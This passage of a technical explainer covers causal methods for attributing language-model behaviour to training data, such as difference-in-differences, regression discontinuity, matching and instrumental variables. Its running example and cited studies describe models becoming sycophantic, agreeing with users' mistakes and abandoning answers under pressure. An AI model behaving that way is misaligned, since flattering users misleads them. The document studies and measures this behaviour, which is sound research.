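Comparing only the "after" scores, −1.70 and −1.90, gives 0.20, which includes the 0.02 by which the batch was already easier to predict. This estimate is also usually noisier than one based on changes in score. If ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints, using changes instead multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − ρ), assuming equal variances throughout. With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to a fifth. Correlations should be high in practice, because some texts remain much harder to predict than others throughout training.

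### What the Pythia models memorized

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training data in order, along with a checkpoint from every 1,000 steps. They studied models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Since they had no checkpoints between those steps, they treated each 1,000 consecutive batches as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences. A server with one graphics processor was enough because the models only had to score text.

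Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. The smallest model showed no lasting memorization. In the others, the remaining memorization of a batch leveled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on it. The pattern over training was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those of the 12-billion-parameter model well.

Memorization measured right after the model trained on a batch was stronger for early batches and broadly followed the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass, the model had forgotten much of the early data, and memorization was strongest for the last batches. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates store new text strongly but also overwrite what the model learned before. Difference-in-differences does not test this explanation. It estimates the effect of training on each group of batches,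 but because the learning rate changes on a fixed schedule, the method can't separate the influence of the learning rate from that of a batch's position in the run.

Pythia's developers had earlier found that data order made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure and statistics. Their own comparison supports this, because counting how many tokens the model predicts correctly missed effects that log-likelihood detected. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training as it unfolds, cites another study that found stronger memorization of later data.

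*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with a more complicated result about order. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents that were similar in source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document in each pair replaced some of the original data. The control was the developers' published run, which had the same seed and otherwise the same data. For each pair, the researchers computed how much better the new model predicted each document than the control did, then took the difference between the two figures. This is also a difference between two differences, but the coin toss removes the need to assume parallel trends.

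Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the average effect at the end was 0.0221 nats per token. Estimates before insertion were within 0.0011 of zero, as expected if there is no anticipation. After insertion they jumped, then decayed. Documents from the first 4,000 steps had an average peak of 0.0843, of which 21% survived. Those from after step 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 and kept 82%, so both groups finished at about 0.018. The learning rate fell linearly to zero during this stage, and Banaei and colleagues warn that the balance between peak size and retention would change under another schedule. The finding that later data are memorized more therefore applies to Pythia's training, and probably to many similar runs, but not to training in general.

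The same experiment also shows why Lesci and colleagues estimate averages for batches instead of single texts. The effect's standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than its mean. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the difference between the two models identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

### Regression discontinuity at the edge of a vocabulary

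A before-and-after comparison is impossible when the treatment applies from the first training step, as it does with a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units the model processes. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how a model's predictions change when a string such as "hello" is a single unit, or subword, rather than two units such as "he" and "llo". The treatment is whether the vocabulary includes the subword. This isn't training-data attribution in the strict sense, because the treatment changes how the training text is split, not which text the model trains on. But it is the clearest use of regression discontinuity inside a trained model.

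*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) lists three ingredients: a score (also called the running variable), a cutoff, and a rule that assigns treatment by comparing the two. Common tokenizers provide all three. Byte-pair encoding, for example, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new subword until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The running variable *γ* is the position at which a subword would join the vocabulary, and the cutoff *K* is the vocabulary size. With a cutoff of 32,000, the vocabulary includes subword 32,000 but not subword 32,001, although the two are about equally common.

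Comparing all subwords inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the former are much more frequent. Close to the cutoff this difference disappears. The key assumption is continuity: without the treatment, the average outcome would change smoothly with position, with no jump at *K*. The effect at the cutoff is then

$$\psi = \lim_{k \uparrow K} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \gamma = k] - \lim_{k \downarrow K} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \gamma = k],$$

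where *Y* is the log-probability that the model assigns to the subword's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they appear. There are too few subwords exactly at the cutoff to estimate these limits directly, so Lesci and colleagues fit a regression within a window of 5,000 subwords around it:

$$Y(v) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{\gamma_v}{1000} + \psi\, W_v + \text{error}.$$

*W* is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope *β* accounts for the gradual change with position, and *ψ* is the remaining jump at the cutoff. In an invented example, subwords 1,000 places inside the cutoff average −7.6 and those 1,000 places outside average −10.7, a gap of 3.1 nats. If the outcome falls by 0.1 nats per thousand places on both sides, position accounts for 0.2 nats of the gap and the effect is 2.9 nats.

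Published models rarely include a list of the subwords that were almost added to the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues therefore built tokenizers with 320,000 subwords, cut them off at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained their own models. The main model had 57 million parameters, not counting the embedding table that turns subwords into numbers, and others had up to 850 million. Each estimate still needed only one trained model, instead of a new model for every subword removed.

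In the main model, the effect was 2.88 nats (−7.72 versus −10.60), so having its own subword made a string about 17 times more probable. With WordPiece, another common tokenizer, the effect was 2.51 nats. In the 850-million-parameter model it was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no effect, because the probability of a string shouldn't depend on how the tokenizer divides it. The effect is very large in an untrained model, because a string without its own subword takes two predictions instead of one. As expected, the effect fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps, but it then slowly grew again as the model improved.

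The estimates were unstable with windows smaller than 500 subwords and settled with at least 1,000 on each side. To limit interference, Lesci and colleagues excluded subwords that were part of larger ones, because if "he" and "hello" are both in the vocabulary, the presence of one affects how often the model sees the other. The estimate is local to subwords near position 32,000 and does not cover the most common words in English, although the nearly flat trend within the window suggests that it may hold somewhat farther out.

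### Training dates as cutoffs, and other models as controls

Later studies have applied both designs to training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) examines models that "forecast" events whose outcomes may already be in their training data. The running variable is the time between a question's resolution and the end of the model's training data. Real forecasting skill should change smoothly with time, so a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff indicates that the model had learned some of the earlier outcomes.

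A simple comparison of scores before and after the cutoff does not work, because models legitimately have more information about the months close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Looking for a jump at the cutoff or subtracting the change in a control model that was not trained on the outcomes avoids this problem. The control must lose accuracy over time at the same rate as the model under study, which is the parallel-trends assumption again. With GPT-5 as the control, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in any of the models they tested this way. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for their main model rose to 0.055 on their scale of squared forecast error.

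Zhang and Stadie also tested the method against a known answer by training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052 in that copy and 0.012 in the other, but the true average benefit on the affected questions was 0.024. Interference explains much of the gap. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model learned to lean toward "no" in general, which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger. A jump can therefore be caused by the training data and still be a poor estimate of memorization. They apply this caution to their one positive finding among recent forecasting models, a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

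In fine-tuning, a developer can create the comparison deliberately, as Singh did with private facts. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) likewise split 111 tasks in a formal specification language into random halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half. The study tested whether a drop in score after renaming everything in a task is evidence of memorization, as researchers often assume. Renaming removed about half of the gain in likelihood from training on a task, but it also lowered scores on unseen tasks by 4.9 points in one model family and 1.3 in another. That loss would have looked like memorization without the second difference, between trained and unseen tasks.

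*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses existing models instead. It compares how well OLMo 2 and Pythia models predict the same sentence, and relates the gap to how often the sentence occurs in each family's training data. The effects of the sentence's length and topic cancel out only to the extent that they are the same for both families.

### A quality threshold for preference pairs

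Developers often discard preference pairs whose quality score falls below a threshold, a practice that seems to suit a regression discontinuity design. Suppose an automated judge scores each pair from 0 to 1 and the developer keeps those that score at least 0.70. Pairs with scores of 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, but the model trains only on those with 0.71. If the developer saved the discarded pairs and their scores, a researcher could estimate how training on a pair changes the model's behavior on that same pair. A suitable outcome is the margin, the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the other reply. If the average margin jumps from 1.1 to 1.4 nats at the threshold, training on a borderline pair widened its margin by 0.3 nats on average.

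The estimate would be wrong if anything else changed at 0.70, for example if the developer also polished the replies in accepted pairs before testing the model on them. Near-copies on opposite sides of the threshold would shrink the jump, because training on one would also affect the model's behavior on the other. Annotators who know the threshold might adjust their work to get pairs over it, and then the pairs on the two sides would no longer be alike.

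With some filters, crossing the threshold only changes the chance that a pair is kept, perhaps because a person reviews the doubtful cases. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a collection of real causal problems for testing AI systems, describes this as a fuzzy design, in which the effect is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in the probability of treatment (here, inclusion). If the chance of inclusion rises from 20% to 80% at the threshold and the average margin rises by 0.18 nats, the effect is 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.3 nats. This estimate applies to the pairs whose inclusion depended on which side of the threshold they fell. It assumes that crossing the threshold affects the margin only through inclusion and never makes a pair less likely to be included.

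Even a valid estimate may not apply to the pairs of interest. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes cutoff designs as highly credible where they exist, but notes that there may be few observations near the cutoff and that the results may not generalize away from it. If the 600 sycophantic pairs in the running example mostly scored above 0.90, because the judge also gives agreement higher scores, the effect at 0.70 would be little help in deciding what to do about them.

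### Why general flattery cancels out

A more basic problem is that the developer wants to explain the model's flattery of users in general, not its treatment of particular pairs. In the running example, comparing mistakes inside and outside the 600 pairs (27% against 24%) missed that general effect, and measurements from before training don't recover it. Suppose that the model then agreed with 15% of mistakes of either kind:

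| Mistakes | Before preference training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 600 pairs | 15% | 27% | +12 points |
| Not in the pairs | 15% | 24% | +9 points |

The estimate is still only 12 − 9 = 3 points. Without the slice, the model would have ended at 18%, so the other 9,400 pairs account for 3 of the 9 points and the slice accounts for 6, which is the effect the developer wants. The table doesn't show this split, because both rows come from a model that trained on all the pairs.

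The general effect cancels out even when parallel trends hold perfectly. It also cancels out in a comparison at a quality threshold. Pairs that scored 0.69 and 0.71 share the same final model, so the model's general tendency to flatter can't differ between them.

The shared effect that cancels out in a within-run comparison can be larger than the effect that remains. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, about 90% of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers on arXiv. Inserting a paper raised its log-likelihood by 0.0232 nats per token relative to its partner. But arXiv papers that the model never trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token over the control run, apparently because the model had seen so many similar papers. The researchers could measure this shared gain only because they had a second training run for comparison. The shared effect is probably even more important in preference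 training, which aims to change how the model replies to new prompts.

If all 600 pairs come in one block, a developer can still measure the change in flattery itself by testing the model on new mistakes just before and just after the block. The rest of training also affects flattery during those steps, so the comparison group has to be another run that follows the same schedule with ordinary pairs in place of the block. This makes it a retraining experiment with one run in each group. If the pairs are spread throughout the data, there is no clear "before", although chance differences in how many fall in each batch could serve as an instrument.

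## Matching and adjustment for measured differences

A company that has trained many models will already have some runs that included a given slice of training data and some that didn't, and comparing them takes almost no extra work. But the company didn't choose at random which runs would include the slice, so the two groups probably differ in other ways too. Matching and adjustment correct for the measured differences.

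Suppose the developer in the running example has an archive of 40 preference-training runs, 20 of which included the 600 sycophantic pairs. Those 20 models agree with users' mistakes 26% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the other 20. The raw gap of 12 points is twice the true effect of 6, partly because the developer mostly used the pairs with a newer base model and with prompts that ask for advice, both of which raise agreement even without the pairs.

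| Base model | Prompts | With the pairs | Without the pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Mostly coding | 2 runs, 14% | 10 runs, 11% | 3 points |
| Older | Mostly advice | 4 runs, 25% | 4 runs, 17% | 8 points |
| Newer | Mostly coding | 4 runs, 23% | 4 runs, 15% | 8 points |
| Newer | Mostly advice | 10 runs, 30% | 2 runs, 21% | 9 points |

Exact matching compares runs only with others in the same row. If each row counts in proportion to its runs with the pairs, the average gap is

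$$\frac{2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 8 + 4 \cdot 8 + 10 \cdot 9}{20} = 8 \text{ points}.$$

This figure estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *A* = 1], which is the effect in the runs that used the pairs. Weighting each row by its total number of runs gives 6.8 points, which estimates the average effect across the whole archive. The two figures differ because the gap is largest in the rows where the developer used the pairs most.

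Matching removed 4 of the 12 points but also made the comparison noisier. Half of the runs with the pairs are in the last row, where only two runs lack them, so those two runs get half the weight in the comparison group. If all runs are equally noisy, the weighted average of that group's 20 runs is about as precise as a simple average of 7 runs.

### Propensity scores and regression

Exact matching soon runs out of matches. Ten yes-or-no features would divide the archive into 1,024 rows, most of them empty. One remedy is to match each run with the *K* most similar runs from the other group. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) gives the estimator, here with *A* for the treatment:

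$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2A_i - 1)\Big(Y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}_K(i)} Y_j\Big).$$

𝓜 is the set of matches for run *i*. The factor 2*A* − 1 is 1 for a run with the pairs and −1 for a run without them, so every difference is "with" minus "without".

Similarity can be hard to define when there are many features. The usual solution is the propensity score, *e*(*X*) = P(*A* = 1 | *X*), the probability of treatment given the measured features. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, credit Rosenbaum and Rubin with showing that if adjusting for all the features would remove the bias, adjusting for the propensity score alone is enough.

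In the archive, the scores for the four rows are 0.17, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.83. The developer can pool the middle two rows because their scores are equal, which gives 24% with the pairs and 16% without them, still a gap of 8 points. A match can compare an older model given advice prompts with a newer one given coding prompts, but such differences cancel out on average because both kinds of run are equally common in the two groups. The developer can also weight each run without the pairs by *e*/(1 − *e*). Each of the ten runs in the first row then counts as a fifth of a run, and each of the two in the last row counts as five. The weighted average is 18%, again 8 points below the 26% with the pairs.

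Researchers don't know the true propensity scores, so they estimate them with a model, which may be wrong. They check the model by testing whether the features have similar distributions in the two groups after matching. They also leave out any feature that the treatment could have changed. For example, if the 600 pairs make replies longer, matching runs on the length of the finished model's replies could hide part of the effect.

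Regression adjustment predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment together. A regression of agreement on the base model, the type of prompt and the presence of the pairs gives a coefficient of 7.1 points for the pairs. This differs from both earlier averages because the regression gives the most weight per run to rows with an even mix of the two groups. Regression can also compensate for missing runs. If the two runs that supply the 21% in the last row were missing, exact matching could not produce an estimate there. A regression on the other runs without the pairs would start from the initial 11%, add 6 points for advice prompts and 4 for the newer model, and predict 21%. This is correct only because the invented effects add up exactly. Many newer estimators combine a propensity model with an outcome model, often using machine learning, so that an error in one of them need not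 bias the result.

### The reason nobody wrote down

All of these methods require that no important confounder is missing from *X*. For the ATT, the formal assumption, called unconfoundedness, is

$$A \perp Y(0) \mid X.$$

In words, among runs with the same measured features, knowing whether a run used the pairs gives no information about how its model would have behaved without the pairs.

The invented archive violates this assumption. Suppose surveys showed that users found the assistant cold, and the developer responded by adding the 600 pairs and telling annotators to favor warmer replies in the rest of the data. The archive lists the pairs but not the surveys or the instruction. If the warmer replies raised agreement by 2 points, the matched gap of 8 points is the true effect of 6 points plus those 2.

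No test can prove unconfoundedness, but a placebo test can cast doubt on it. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, so the estimated effect should be zero. For example, the developer could compare the matched runs' agreement rates just before preference training. A gap at that point would mean the groups differed in some other way. In this case the test would show no gap, because the warmer replies and the 600 pairs entered at the same stage. A better placebo outcome would be one that warmer replies change and the 600 pairs do not, such as how often the model opens with a friendly greeting, but the developer would think of it only if they already suspected the warmer replies.

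### Checking estimates against an experiment

The strongest check is to use observational data to estimate an effect that an experiment has already measured. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work program, which randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to receive job training or not. As Imbens and Xu recount, LaLonde kept the trained group but replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, the CPS and the PSID. He tested whether standard regression methods could recover the experimental result. In the experiment, training raised men's earnings by $886 a year. The estimates based on the surveys varied widely and were often large and negative.

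The surveyed men were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, they earned an average of about $14,000 in the CPS and $19,000 in the PSID, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the data with propensity scores, using only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. Their estimates were close to the experimental effect in this subsample, which was $1,794. They attributed the close match to using only the surveyed men who were comparable with the trainees.

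*Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (Smith and Todd) found that the matched estimates were highly sensitive to the sample and to the variables in the propensity score. *Practical propensity score matching* (Dehejia, 2005) replied that each sample needs its own propensity model, chosen to balance the features without looking at the outcomes. The last column below shows the results when Dehejia applied models chosen for other samples.

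| Sample of men | Experiment | Matched to CPS | Matched to PSID | Range with other samples' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's | $886 | $880 | $863 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's | $2,717 | $2,705 | $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

The matched estimates had standard errors of $817 to $1,474, so luck must explain much of the agreement to within $25 in two of the samples. Dehejia argued that a careful researcher without an experiment would notice that the estimates for those two samples were unstable and reject them, but would accept the estimates for the middle sample. That sample includes two years of earnings before the training, and he and Wahba had already found that their results were not robust with only one year.

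Imbens and Xu's reanalysis casts doubt even on the middle sample. With CPS controls, several modern methods came close to $1,794, and discarding men without a good counterpart brought the estimates closer together. With PSID controls, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After similar trimming they were all negative, although the experimental effect for the remaining men was $306 (the errors were large enough that this difference could be due to chance). The placebo test failed with both surveys, because every method estimated that the training had greatly reduced earnings in 1975, before it began. Overlap makes the estimates from different methods more similar, but they can still all be wrong. In a separate study of lottery winners, which had data on six years of prior earnings, the placebo tests supported the assumption.

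For training runs, the closest equivalent of an earnings history is the behavior of earlier checkpoints. The developer should measure how often each model agreed with mistakes after pretraining and after SFT, then match on those rates and on the base model's name. The developer could also use the two dozen randomized runs to repeat LaLonde's test, and would find that the archive gives an estimate of 8 points while the experiment gives about 6. That difference would be a reason to distrust the archive for this slice, though its estimates might be more accurate for slices that the developer chose for well-documented reasons.

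In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on very small language models, asking how a model's performance on a task depends on the number of examples in its training data. They generated the data from probabilistic automata, which are machines that produce strings of symbols by moving at random between states. In the observational version, they drew ordinary datasets from many automata and compared performance with how often the target event happened to occur. In the experimental version, they sampled data in which the event occurred a chosen number of times, whichever automaton they used.

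The two versions gave different answers in all three settings, and in one the trend reversed. They differed because of confounding. Automata that rarely produce an event also differ in other ways that affect how hard the task is to learn, such as the length of their strings. The observational version didn't adjust for these differences, so its result corresponds to the raw 12-point gap in the archive. The comparison shows that confounding can be severe even in a simple system, but it doesn't show whether matching would have fixed it.

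### Word counts and factual predictions

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied matching to pretraining data without retraining a model on altered data. They studied models that fill in a blank, as in "Barack Obama was born in [blank]", and asked whether simple word counts in the training data affect the answer. Each unit combines a subject, an object, a relation and a wording, such as Paris, France, "capital of" and "X is the capital of Y". One trained model therefore provides thousands of units.

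The study began with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In this graph, facts about the world influence how often two names appear together. The facts, these co-occurrence counts and the choice of wording produce sentences, the sentences make up the dataset, and the dataset shapes the model. The model and the prompt determine the prediction. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means one variable has no direct effect on another.

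The graph indicates which variables to adjust for. If *X* contains the right ones, the effect of setting the treatment to *a* follows from the back-door formula:

$$P(Y \mid do(A = a)) = \sum_x P(Y \mid A = a, X = x)\, P(X = x).$$

The term *do*(*A* = *a*) means that someone sets the treatment rather than just observing it. The same calculation gave 6.8 points for the archive, where the rows were the values of *x* and all the runs counted equally.

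Elazar and colleagues estimated the effects of the exact sentence, the wording and the subject. They measured the first by comparing two wordings of the same fact, only one of which appears in the training data. For example, the data contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". For the other two effects, the treated object is the one that appears most often with a given wording or subject, and the control is the next most common object. Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so Apple is the treated object and Google is the control. The test of subjects also included prompts with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to [blank]", because a model that relies only on the subject would predict "Apple" for those as well.

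The estimates below are differences in percentage points in how often the model's answer is the object in question.

| Model | Exact sentence is in the data | Object most common with the wording | Object most common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 MultiBERTs, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
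| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

The MultiBERTs differ only in their random seeds, and their estimates had standard deviations of about 1 point or less. The averages combine very different effects across relations. In these models, the effect of the most common companion was 58 points for capitals and almost zero for occupations. Elazar and colleagues also tested untrained models, for which the estimates should be zero because the data cannot have affected them. The estimates for subjects were within half a point of zero, but those for wordings reached 3.6 points in either direction, so the smaller estimates in that column deserve little confidence.

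Elazar and colleagues assume that they measured every confounder. They call this assumption strong and untestable, and leave analyzing its possible failure to later work. A more specific problem is that they adjusted for co-occurrence counts in only five broad bins. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, yet both counts fall in the top bin. The estimate for such a pair therefore combines the effect of being the most frequent co-occurrence with the effect of a tenfold difference in frequency.

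Elazar later took part in the retraining experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues. Replacing the documents that mention both terms of a fact weakened the model's knowledge of it but did not eliminate it. Together, the two studies make it likely that co-occurrence matters but is only part of the explanation. Their models and changes to the data differ too much to use one study's numbers to confirm the other's.

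### Regressions across released models

Training data could also explain differences in general behavior between released models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis of this kind, covering 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues recorded each model's architecture and the makeup of its pretraining data, then used regression trees to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these features to model size and the amount of data reduced prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

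Models with more code in their training data scored higher on programming and lower on several tests of language and common sense. A code share of 15% to 25% seemed the best compromise. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. These findings come from Shapley values, which divide each of the regression's predictions among its features. The values show how the predictions depend on the share of code, but they would equal the causal effect of code only if the regression omitted nothing important.

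Liu and colleagues recognized this and trained several new models with 460 million parameters, changing only the mixture. The results mostly agreed with the regression, except that the loss on TruthfulQA was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%. These models make the findings about data more credible than the regression alone could, but only at one small size and early in training.

Ninety-two models also provide fewer than 92 independent observations of training data, because models in one family usually share a dataset. A family with eight sizes provides eight observations of scale but roughly one of data. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, compares sizes within families to estimate the effect of scale while the pretraining mixture stays fixed. Its models with known shares of English text fall into three groups: Apertus with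 40%, EuroLLM with 50%, and OLMo 2 and 3 with 90%. Any estimate of the effect of English from those groups would compare only three developers, whose models also differ in almost everything else.

Secrecy about training data limits these regressions further. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases and found that only three adequately described how much of the data came from each domain. None of those three was among the 27 releases that published weights without open data and code. Newer documentation isn't reliably better, since disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in only six. An analysis restricted to well-documented models would mainly cover models from open research projects, which may not resemble commercial models.

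Liu and colleagues filled the gaps by having each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classifying the results. For models whose true share of web-like text was known, the share in the generated text correlated with it at 0.92. However, the generated text also depends on the rest of the training recipe, so using it to measure the data can introduce new confounding.

Overlap is also poor because so much changes from year to year. There may be no large recent model trained on an older style of mixture to use as a match. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some sizes and mixtures are overrepresented and that developers choose which models to release. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) offers a cleaner alternative, with a set of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their training dataset. It also lists scores for outside models but labels these comparisons as uncontrolled.

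### Preference data and general behavior

No published study appears to have matched preference pairs, or slices of them, to estimate a change in a general behavior such as flattery. Liu and colleagues excluded models with any post-training, so their regressions provide no evidence about preference data. Some related studies use these methods for other purposes. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) applies propensity scores to a language model's outputs, but the treatment is the wording of the prompt. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026), a study of medical models that predict age, matches patients with healthy people by age and sex, then attributes the difference in the model's predictions to its training data. It matches only test subjects, not training examples.

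*Don't Blame The Preferences* studied sycophancy by testing models after each training stage and scoring the training datasets by how strongly they activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were used in supervised fine-tuning. The paper calls these scores suggestive, not causally definitive.

Comparing released models that share a base comes closer to matching, because it holds all of pretraining fixed. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories. They measured how much more often a model abandoned an answer when a user objected than when the user made a neutral remark. From the same OLMo 3 base, the Instruct version became less likely to give in to pressure and the Think version more likely, each by about 0.15 or less on a probability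 scale. Because their post-training recipes differ in many ways, this difference can't be attributed to any one slice of the training data.

Huang and Cai also found that pressure changes the answers of models from the same base on different questions. They tried to predict which questions these would be for the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after accounting for how its answers changed without pressure. Predictions based on its own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, but those based on a sibling with different post-training removed only 19%. A developer who matches models by their average rate of agreement may therefore be pairing models with different weaknesses, and should also compare the pattern across questions.

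A company's own archive is a better place to try matching than the public record, because the company knows exactly what data each run used. It would still need enough runs that differ in the slice of data being studied but are otherwise similar, and notes explaining each choice of data. Without those notes, the company has to find runs in which something unrelated to the model's behavior, such as a contractor's late delivery, determined whether the slice was included.

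## Instrumental variables: using chance differences in which data were used

A contractor's late delivery could serve as an instrument, which is something that changes which data a developer uses and affects the model's behavior only through that change. Economists began developing the method in the 1920s because people usually choose their own treatments, often for reasons researchers can't measure. An instrument could therefore remove the bias caused by the unrecorded instruction about warmer replies, which matching could not do.

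Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates the method with an experiment on flu vaccination. Researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Vaccination itself was still a choice, so comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients could be misleading. That comparison suggests that the vaccine did nothing, because 8.5% of both groups went to the hospital for flu-related reasons. Comparing patients by the letter gives a different picture:

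| Physician | Patients | Vaccinated | Hospitalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the letter | 1,472 | 30.8% | 7.8% |
| Did not | 1,389 | 18.9% | 9.3% |

The letter raised vaccination by about 12 points and lowered hospitalization by about 1.5 points. If it worked only by causing vaccinations, then 100 letters' worth of patients had 12 extra vaccinations and 1.5 fewer hospitalizations. The Wald estimator divides one difference by the other. With *Z* for the instrument and *A* for the treatment, it is

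$$\hat\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[A \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid Z=0]}.$$

Before rounding, the ratio is −12.5 points. Its standard error is about 9 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

### What an instrument must satisfy

The ratio has a causal meaning only under four conditions. Relevance means the instrument changes the treatment, as the letter did. Independence means the instrument is as good as randomly assigned. Exclusion means the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. This would be false if the letter also prompted physicians to give other advice about avoiding flu. Monotonicity means the instrument never pushes anyone away from the treatment, which here requires that no patient skipped the vaccine because of the letter.

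Under these conditions, about 19% of the patients would have had the vaccine with or without the letter, and 69% would have gone without it either way. The letter did not change whether these patients were vaccinated, so by exclusion it did not change their outcomes. The whole drop in hospitalization must come from the remaining 12%, whom statisticians call compliers. The ratio is the average effect of the vaccine on compliers only, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the local average treatment effect.

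Without monotonicity or a similar condition, a valid instrument doesn't identify any meaningful average effect, as Angrist and Imbens (1995) show in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Suppose a letter persuaded 20% of patients to have the vaccine and annoyed another 8% into refusing it. If the vaccine lowers the risk by 5 points in the first group and 12.5 in the second, the letter's effects on the two groups cancel out, and the estimate is zero even though the vaccine helps everyone.

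In the running example, the unit is a training run and the instrument is whether the contractor delivered on time. Suppose the developer used the 600 sycophantic pairs in 80% of the runs scheduled after an on-time delivery and in 30% of those scheduled after a late one. If the models from these two groups of runs agree with users' mistakes 22.8% and 19.8% of the time, respectively, the estimated effect of the pairs is 3 / 0.5 = 6 percentage points. This estimate applies only to runs in which the delivery date determined whether the pairs were used, so it doesn't cover projects for which the developer would have waited for a late delivery.

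Imbens describes a similar natural instrument from a fish market, where storms at sea reduce the catch without changing how much fish people want at a given price. The delivery date is harder to defend as an instrument. Exclusion fails if the same shipment contained other data, or if the delay shortened training. Independence fails if the contractor tends to be late with difficult orders. The method also needs many runs, because halving the difference in inclusion halves the difference in behavior, which roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

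### Random batch order

Developers usually shuffle their training data using a random seed that is unrelated to why they chose the data. But in ordinary training, the order doesn't affect which examples the model trains on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), for instance, every model trained on the same 200,000 examples five times, and the seed changed only their order within each pass. The seed therefore fails the relevance condition, and the denominator of the Wald ratio is zero.

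The order can still affect the model in other ways, which would violate exclusion. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a tumor-detection model whose performance varied surprisingly with the order of its training data. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports evidence that a model learned information present only in the order of the examples.

A shuffle does change inclusion if the developer tests the model partway through the data. The developer can then treat each pair as a unit and its margin as the outcome, and compare pairs the model has already trained on with pairs it has not yet reached. Because the shuffle alone decides which group a pair falls in, this is an ordinary experiment with perfect compliance, and using the shuffle as an instrument adds nothing. General flattery cancels out of the comparison, as it does in difference-in-differences.

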